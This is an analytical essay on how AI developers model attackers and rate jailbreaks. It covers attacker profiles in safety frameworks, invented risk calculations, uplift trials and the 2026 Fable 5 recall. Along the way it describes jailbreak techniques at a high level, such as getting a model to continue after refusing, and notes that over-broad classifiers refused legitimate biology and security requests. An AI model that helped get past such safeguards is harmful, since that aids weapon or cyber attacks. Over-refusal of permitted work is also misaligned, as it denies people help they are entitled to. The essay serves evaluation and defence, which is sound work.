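None of the misuse cases described above involves a biological attack. Fraud and password theft happen often enough for a provider to count them and tighten its safeguards after the first losses. A developer can't wait for a biological attack before deciding which attacker to test against, because a single engineered epidemic could kill more people than all of the cases above combined.

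A record with no such attacks is also weak evidence that they are unlikely. If they happened at random at an average rate of one a year, we would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. If each one killed 10,000 people, three years without an attack would be consistent with an expected toll anywhere from zero to about 10,000 deaths a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harms that nobody could have caused in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because these harms are new, there will almost certainly be no record of past cases. OpenAI says that past deployments are useful for understanding existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards before anyone has been harmed.

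Developers start with an outcome and work backward to the people who could cause it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises companies to identify the worst outcomes first, partly from precedents such as the NotPetya cyberattack. It then advises them to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and which attackers and intentions they are considering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes drawing on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

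### Actor profiles in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two kinds of attacker who might seek chemical or biological weapons. The first is a person or group that wants to make a known weapon and has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second is a team that wants to develop a new weapon and has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. This team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists.

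OpenAI divides attackers in much the same way. A model reaches its "High" biological threshold if it meaningfully helps novices (people with basic relevant training) create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without people. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, still assesses biological capability at these two levels.

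Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for less severe risks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that version also raised the standard for protecting model weights to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company's models had not yet reached a critical level.

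| Attacker | Safeguards meant to stop them | What the developers exclude or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with basic training | Refusals, classifiers, vague answers to risky questions, account bans | Anthropic expects to keep novices out but gives no guarantee |
| Expert-backed team | Classifiers that cover more subjects, vetting of users, protection of model weights | Anthropic doesn't promise to stop such a team; OpenAI would halt development at "Critical" until it had set a safeguard standard |
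| State | Stronger versions of the same measures | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry but won't commit to them alone |
| Insider | Access controls and logs of internal work | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its current security standard in 2025; Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases |

Anthropic plans weaker protections for its own models than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that once a model can help develop new weapons, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. For its own model with that ability, it plans to extend its existing protections, which are designed for less capable attackers, to more kinds of request. The company argues that acting alone wouldn't make the world safe if competitors used weak safeguards. Testing whether Anthropic has kept its promises therefore requires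 a weaker attacker than testing whether the public is safe.

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it considers what other public models already offer. If several companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, each model might provide little uplift by Google DeepMind's measure but a great deal by OpenAI's.

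Some safeguards work much better against one attacker profile than another. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes training models to answer biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses with high-level insights an expert can use, while withholding the detail a novice would need. This is a sensible way to stop novices and still help researchers, but a malicious expert would get the same insights.

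Anthropic had more capable attackers in mind when it released Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programs. Anthropic's classifiers couldn't yet separate disguised requests from legitimate ones, so at launch they sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

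### The risk sum

The expected harm from a model's help is the sum, over types of attacker, of

*N* × *t* × *b* × *u* × *h*.

*N* is the number of attackers of that type, *t* is the chance that each one tries in a given year, and *b* is the chance that an attempt gets past the defense. Uplift, *u*, is how much the model's help raises the chance that the attack succeeds, and *h* is the harm if the attack succeeds. Every number in the table below is invented.

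| | Novices | Expert-backed teams | State programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers (*N*) | 100,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of trying in a year (*t*) | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of getting past the defense (*b*) | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| Uplift, in percentage points (*u*) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per successful attack (*h*) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **5** | **25** | **9** |
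| If someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| If the model can help teams build a weapon that kills 100,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 9 |

The novices make 100 attempts a year and the teams make one, so the teams matter more only if a team's attempt is more than 100 times as dangerous as a novice's. While the defense works, it is 500 times as dangerous, because a team is 50 times as likely to get through and gains ten times as much from the model's help. The states get past the defense most often but gain little, since they already employ specialists.

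Once a universal jailbreak is published, novices become a larger risk than expert teams, because they can now get through as easily. A team's attempt is then only ten times as dangerous as a novice's, and there are still 100 times as many novices. In the last row, teams are again the larger risk, because the model can now help with a much deadlier weapon. A developer whose model can do that shouldn't rely on tests that imitate novices.

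Averages can hide the danger from a published jailbreak. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one appears and works all year. The novices then cause 54.5 expected deaths a year, 92% of them from the one year in ten when the defense fails for everybody. If the provider blocked the jailbreak after a month, expected deaths in a bad year would fall from 500 to about 46. Testers should therefore measure how quickly a provider notices and fixes a jailbreak, as well as how hard the jailbreak is to find.

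### Why developers look for universal jailbreaks

A biological attack takes many steps, and a novice would probably need help with most of them. OpenAI expects such an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting. Anthropic reasons similarly in the 2025 revision that excluded sophisticated insiders. It worries about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and it considers a universal jailbreak a more likely cause of this than theft of the weights.

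A universal jailbreak is very valuable to a novice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 50 answers, each answer needs its own narrow jailbreak that takes three hours to find, and each search carries a 5% chance of a ban that ends the project. Getting all 50 answers would take 150 hours of searching, and the attacker would have only about an 8% chance of finishing without a ban. A universal jailbreak might take 40 hours to find, but the attacker has to find it only once and can share it with others. Testing for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic's bounties do, is therefore a good way to test a defense against novices.

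The argument is much weaker for an attacker who needs only one more answer. With the same numbers, that attacker spends three hours and has a 95% chance of success. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, and the result would barely be relevant to this attacker.

Such attackers may be rare. Someone who can do 49 of the 50 steps can often find the last one in a journal or ask a colleague, so the model adds little. The missing step may also be a laboratory skill, which takes many rounds of troubleshooting to learn. Anthropic's description of the expert-backed team also assumes a long project, with help from design through dissemination.

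But some steps are hard because few people know how to do them, and a team planning an attack may be afraid to ask those people. A model that answers one difficult question could help such a team more than one that answers 50 easy ones. The teams in the table would also get past the defense about 95% of the time instead of 50%, which nearly doubles the number of deaths they would be expected to cause.

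Developers can test for this attacker by asking experts which steps stop real projects and giving red-teamers each step as a separate target. They would then measure how long it takes to get a full answer on any one step. Averaging over all the steps would hide the one the defense protects least, and so would counting only attacks that get answers on every step.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether the model will help with evading screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness in the model's own training.

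### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe to release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can and argues that safeguards prevent misuse.

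*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer. The attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A plan counts as an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a malicious user would ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve would stay near zero and then rise sharply for someone who finds a universal jailbreak, while it would rise slowly throughout for someone who relies on narrow jailbreaks.

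The developer doesn't enforce bans during the test because they would interrupt it. Red-teamers learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the time needed to replace it to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. This avoids the problem with ban-exempt testing described earlier, although experts have to estimate the effect of illegal methods, such as identity theft, that testers can't use.

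The developer then combines these results with estimates of how long novices would keep trying. The expected annual harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and again with no model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

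Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice can make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

The guarded model gives the same chance of success, but later, when more people have given up.

For example, suppose an attack needs 300 answers and a novice can get ten a day from an unguarded model, so the attack would take 30 days. Suppose 40% of novices would persist that long, and 2% of those would succeed. With 20 attempts a year and 5,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days and only 5% of novices would continue for 120 days, the toll falls to 100. If novices with no model at all would cause 20 deaths a year, the guarded model adds 80 and the unguarded one adds 780. These numbers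 are also invented, but a developer can use the same method to convert "90 days of red-team effort" into additional expected deaths a year and compare that figure with a limit.

Clymer and colleagues would keep testing after release, because outsiders may discover and share new jailbreaks. The developer in their proposal also watches black markets and buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay. In a simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the estimated risk took three months to pass the limit because attacks take time to prepare. A developer who fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would therefore be in time, but would be too late if an attack took only days to prepare.

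The calculation covers only novices, who are one column of the invented table. A developer who uses it has to show separately that the model can't give dangerous help to anyone else, and Anthropic's description of Fable 5 suggests that this would be hard for the strongest models. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their case is hard to make when an attacker could cause great harm with a few requests. Then *E*(*r*) may be only a few hours, which would discourage almost nobody.

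Clymer and colleagues also simplify their model by treating attempts as independent, assuming that a new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, and counting time as the only thing the AI assistant changes. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is probably most useful for showing which inputs matter, such as how quickly novices give up.

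### What uplift trials have measured

Uplift is one of the few terms in the risk sum that researchers can measure experimentally. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models and others with only the internet. The participants had little laboratory experience, with the two groups averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale that measured it.

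The models made no significant difference to how many participants completed the core tasks. About four people with the models (5.2%) completed them, compared with about five people without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. It would have reliably detected only a rise to about 22% or more. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the models could still have given a small minority important help. Such help would matter in the risk sum, where the invented uplift for novices was only half a percentage point.

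*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices scored slightly lower with models (0.534) than without (0.582). Better performance on computer-based tasks therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better results in a laboratory, and a developer who estimates uplift only from question-and-answer tests may overestimate it.

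The laboratory result is not an upper limit on what later models can do. Anthropic says that Fable 5, released about a year after the models in the trial, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. In November 2026, SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. Neither assessment measured what novices can do in a laboratory with these models, so the size of the change is unknown. The trial also did not include expert-backed teams, which might need only the kind of knowledge that models are good at providing.

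### Are the profiles guesses?

Nobody knows how many novices would attempt a biological attack or how long they would persist. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because historical and experimental data are lacking, but it says rough estimates can still indicate the scale of the harm and help it decide which scenarios to work on first.

That reply holds only when the differences between scenarios are larger than the errors in the estimates. In the invented table, expert-backed teams cause five times as many expected deaths as novices while the defense works. If the estimate of how many teams exist were ten times too high, novices would cause more expected deaths than the teams, and a developer who had tested only against expert teams because of that ranking would have made a mistake.

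Other conclusions hold even if the estimates behind them are very wrong. A published universal jailbreak raises novices' chance of getting past the defense from 1% to 100%, which multiplies the expected harm from novices by 100. That factor doesn't depend on how many novices there are or how many people an attack would kill, because both unknowns cancel out. Testers can measure the chance of getting past the defense directly, so this part of the argument depends least on guesswork.

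A developer who tests only against the attackers in misuse records is still guessing, because that choice in effect assumes that nobody will try to use the model for a biological attack.

A more serious worry is that companies choose the attackers their own products must resist. A company that finds an attacker profile too demanding can narrow it, move it from its own plans to its recommendations, or argue that competitors' models are just as dangerous. These moves may be reasonable. Anthropic, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders on the grounds that a few employees add little to a risk that comes mainly from large numbers of users. But outsiders can judge such an argument only if the company publishes it and the estimates behind it.

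Overestimating attackers is also harmful because it leads developers to block legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifiers reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Many of the earlier blocks had affected people with questions about symptoms or lab results. Professional biologists still can't use the model for much of their work. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models, and with participants who have the training of an expert-backed team, would help developers decide how much of this blocking is justified.

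## The 2026 Fable 5 dispute and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. No agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer should withdraw a model. Officials and the company argued largely about the threat model. The dispute led Anthropic, and later an industry body, to propose scales for rating jailbreaks.

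### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5, its less guarded counterpart for partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organizations access for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company.

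On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

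The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

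The order was poorly matched to the threat. It would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, but not a security team at a British hospital. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from foreign adversaries. In practice, the order became a complete recall, which also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for.

### What each side counted as a break

Officials worried about everything the underlying model could do. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the bar set by Mythos. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. If only safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, a known way past them is dangerous even if the first person to use it found nothing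 important. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic judged the technique only by what it added to tools people already had. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

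Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask, and that every AI model needs to be able to help defenders in this way.

Officials were therefore comparing the release of Fable 5 with keeping a Mythos-level model from the public until the government was ready, while Anthropic was comparing it with a market in which anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The same jailbreak can be serious by the first comparison and trivial by the second.

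Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but the only comparison it describes is on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. That comparison shows that those vulnerabilities were easy to find, but not that the technique works only on easy ones. An attacker can ask a model to fix the flaws in any codebase. A better test would use the technique on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 with the original classifiers failed to find any of 60 such vulnerabilities, the technique's true success rate on similar ones would probably be below about 5%.

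The officials' position has a different weakness, because hardly any model could stay on the market if any known bypass were reason to withdraw it. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A strong defense can still have a flaw that needs fixing, but officials gave no public evidence that this bypass led to anything dangerous.

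All of these parties had interests in the outcome. Anthropic was losing access to its own product and ran the comparison tests itself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Fable 5 through its cloud service, but it also develops competing models. Its spokesperson didn't confirm the calls and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. The administration had a long-running conflict with Anthropic over the use of the company's models, and one person familiar with the order called the order a "de-facto licensing regime". Moussouris works in vulnerability disclosure, which depends on people being free to look for flaws.

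### Pliny's claim

Also in June, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, known for attacking new models soon after their release, claimed in a post to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said the method got the model to continue after it had refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but didn't disable the separate classifiers that protect against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic said that a true jailbreak would have to get past these safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

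This definition is narrower than the one Anthropic used on June 30, when it described jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic counts refusal training among those safeguards, so Pliny's method could qualify as a jailbreak of one layer without defeating the whole system.

Breaking one layer can still make the whole defense easier to beat. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and the classifiers independently stop 99.9% of the rest. One request in 10,000 gets through both. If an attacker can reliably get past the refusals, one in 1,000 gets through, so they need a tenth as many attempts.

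Anthropic didn't accept that Pliny had broken the complete system. At the end of June it said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. FAR.AI didn't find a universal jailbreak in its tests the following month either.

### The safety margin

Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor partly because of where it fell in the classifiers' coverage. In early July, it published a list of what these classifiers should and shouldn't block, in four categories.

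| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until it can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
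| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got requests in this margin past the classifiers but did not elicit the harmful behavior that the margin is meant to prevent.

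Anthropic's own list rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk but exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The model's exploit demonstration therefore seems to belong in a category that the classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a demonstration any small model could write gives an attacker nothing. But that is an argument about uplift, and a tester who marks each response against the list would still record a break.

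A wider margin blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks any request above a cutoff. Legitimate security requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of 2.5, the classifier blocks 0.6% of legitimate requests and misses 6.7% of harmful ones. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 widens the margin, and the classifier then blocks 6.7% of legitimate requests and misses 0.6% of harmful ones.

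If a million legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones arrive each day, the lower cutoff stops about six more harmful requests and blocks about 60,000 more legitimate ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request does more damage than 10,000 false refusals.

A wide margin can also make a jailbreak less effective. Suppose a trick lowers every danger score by 1. With the cutoff at 1.5, a mildly suspicious request that scored 2 now gets through, but a typical harmful request falls only from 4 to 3 and remains blocked. To get the harmful request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by at least 2.5, compared with 1.5 under the less cautious cutoff.

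This protection depends on the classifier recognizing dangerous requests. If an attacker can make a request for malware look like a cake recipe, its score may drop below the entire margin. A wide margin also provides little protection against decomposition, because each piece of the request may score close to 0 without being disguised.

### False refusals during a break-in

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flags legitimate requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic says the behavior the classifier blocks was routine defensive work, so the extra false refusals came with little added protection unless the officials were right to fear what else the technique could do.

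These refusals especially hurt people responding to a break-in, who have to read logs, study the intruder's malware and find out which other machines were reached. Anthropic lists most of this work as benign. But responders may also need to reproduce the exploit to check that a patch works, or test whether their antivirus software would miss the malware. These requests look much like exploit development and evasion, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits.

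If a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of a response team's requests, a team that sends 100 requests on the first night can expect five to be blocked. The intruder, meanwhile, may be using an uncensored model that never refuses.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so the team can still get some help. How much the team loses depends on how much worse Opus 4.8 is at the task. If Opus 4.8 does the task equally well, the team loses little, but the block also provides little protection, since an attacker could use Opus 4.8 too. The team loses most on difficult tasks, where Fable 5 is much better, and an attacker would also gain most from getting past the classifier on those tasks.

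Anthropic can't remove this conflict by moving the cutoff. It plans to keep blocking high-risk work until it can better restrict access to users it knows are legitimate. Relying on such access is risky, because Glasswing's vetted partners lost Mythos 5 in the recall along with everyone else.

### Four criteria and a scale

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

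The rating combines four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if an attacker needs expertise to separate the useful answers from the wrong ones.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
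- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and gets full marks if it is public or might as well be.

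The last two criteria, ease of weaponization and discoverability, rate how easy a jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to find. FAR.AI's dollar estimates measure the cost of the search, so they bear on discoverability. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find could still score high on ease of weaponization if anyone can paste it into a chat.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level. Raters can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

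Adding scores is consistent with the risk sum in the previous section, which multiplied its terms, if each point multiplies risk by the same factor. For example, if every point triples the risk, then scores of *a* and *b* multiply it by 3^*a* × 3^*b* = 3^(*a* + *b*), which is the same as adding the scores first. Stopping when the capability gain is zero is also consistent, because multiplying anything by zero uplift gives zero.

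But a point may not raise the risk equally on every criterion. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies the risk by ten and a point of discoverability only doubles it. A jailbreak with one more point of capability gain and one fewer of discoverability than another would have the same total score but five times the risk. Anthropic would need evidence from real attacks to set these weights properly, and too little misuse has been recorded to provide it.

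### A narrow and a universal jailbreak

The table applies the criteria to the Amazon technique and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In the hypothetical case, a private team spends months finding one prompt that gets the model to write malware, develop exploits and break into networks, at a level no other public model can match.

| Criterion | Amazon technique | Invented universal jailbreak |
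|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, on Anthropic's evidence | Top score |
| Breadth | Not needed; it found several vulnerabilities | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed; the request seems to have been simple | High, since the prompt works on the second try |
| Discoverability | Not needed; Amazon reported it within three days of release | Zero while the team keeps it secret |
| Likely result | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

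The Amazon technique gets the lowest rating only because its capability gain is low. Anyone could think of asking a model to fix flawed code, so the technique might have scored quite high on discoverability and ease of weaponization. If it had also worked on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find, it might have rated close to the universal jailbreak. The scale can't settle the June dispute until someone tests the technique on harder vulnerabilities.

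If the private team posted its prompt online, the discoverability score would rise from zero to the maximum, even though the model and the prompt had not changed. Ratings should therefore be dated, and the developer should revise them when a secret method leaks.

A narrow jailbreak can also be very serious. Suppose a technique works only once but finds an unknown, critical flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. It would score 0 for breadth, yet that flaw could be all a capable attacker needs. Anthropic gives almost exactly this case as a reason to raise the severity level. In its June 12 statement, the company stressed that the Amazon finding was "narrow", but narrowness alone doesn't show that a jailbreak is harmless.

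### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have rated as severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. Finding it today would add no capability because every scanner detects it.

That is sensible for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it means a rating can fall without anyone improving the defense. As weaker models catch up with Fable 5, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will drop toward CJS-0. The lower ratings would be correct because Fable 5 would add less to what attackers can do, but attackers would have more help available in total.

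The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this problem for AI risk assessments in general. A moving baseline responds to changes in the world but may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk. For example, if each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from those already available, ten releases can multiply the total by about 2.6, although no single release looks dangerous. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase but could hold back a careful company while competitors released models with weaker safeguards.

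Raters also have to decide whether the baseline includes other models that an attacker could jailbreak. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with what other models would do without a bypass. But FAR.AI's later price estimates for Grok 4.5 suggest that an attacker can also jailbreak a competing model cheaply. If raters include jailbroken models in the baseline, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Including them may accurately reflect the attacker's choices, but it gives the industry a perverse incentive. Publishing two ratings, one with jailbroken competitors in the baseline and one without, would show the effect.

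### From a rating to a response

A developer with an accurate severity rating still has to decide how to respond to a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two other systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently an organization should respond. Anthropic's scale covers severity and includes some clues to likelihood.

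Anthropic has promised immediate preliminary measures only for the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, when it is too late for an early response. The company is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne.

Four days before the controls ended, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government create its own process for handling jailbreaks. The government would collect reports in one place, assess their severity and base its response on that severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground.

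A graded response would have been possible in June. Anthropic was already sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and it could perhaps have done the same with every request to find vulnerabilities while it studied the Amazon report. Defenders would have temporarily lost Fable 5's help with that work, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The public accounts don't show that either side proposed this.

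Under Anthropic's draft, developers could also end up scoring their own products. The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but it applies only after someone has set the initial score. Since each level is several times as serious as the one below, a small disagreement about capability gain could make a large difference to the rated severity. If each level were five times as serious as the last, a developer who rated a jailbreak two levels too low would understate its severity by a factor of 25.

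In AI Frontiers, Gleave and his co-authors, who test models from outside, complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It could also have an outside body score each finding before seeing Anthropic's score, and publish both.

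In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system modeled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft. A shared system would make it harder for one company to invent a lenient scale. But the Forum's members, including Anthropic and Amazon, are AI developers that all benefit from low ratings. Any system that grades capability gain also needs a rule for choosing the baseline.

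Both proposals rate jailbreaks after someone has found them, so a list of ratings is a poor measure of a system's robustness. A model with ten low-rated jailbreaks may have had more testers than a model with none. To use such a scale before release, a developer could set a target, such as that five experts with three months and $100,000 should find nothing above CJS-2. Red-teamers could then try to find a jailbreak rated higher than that.
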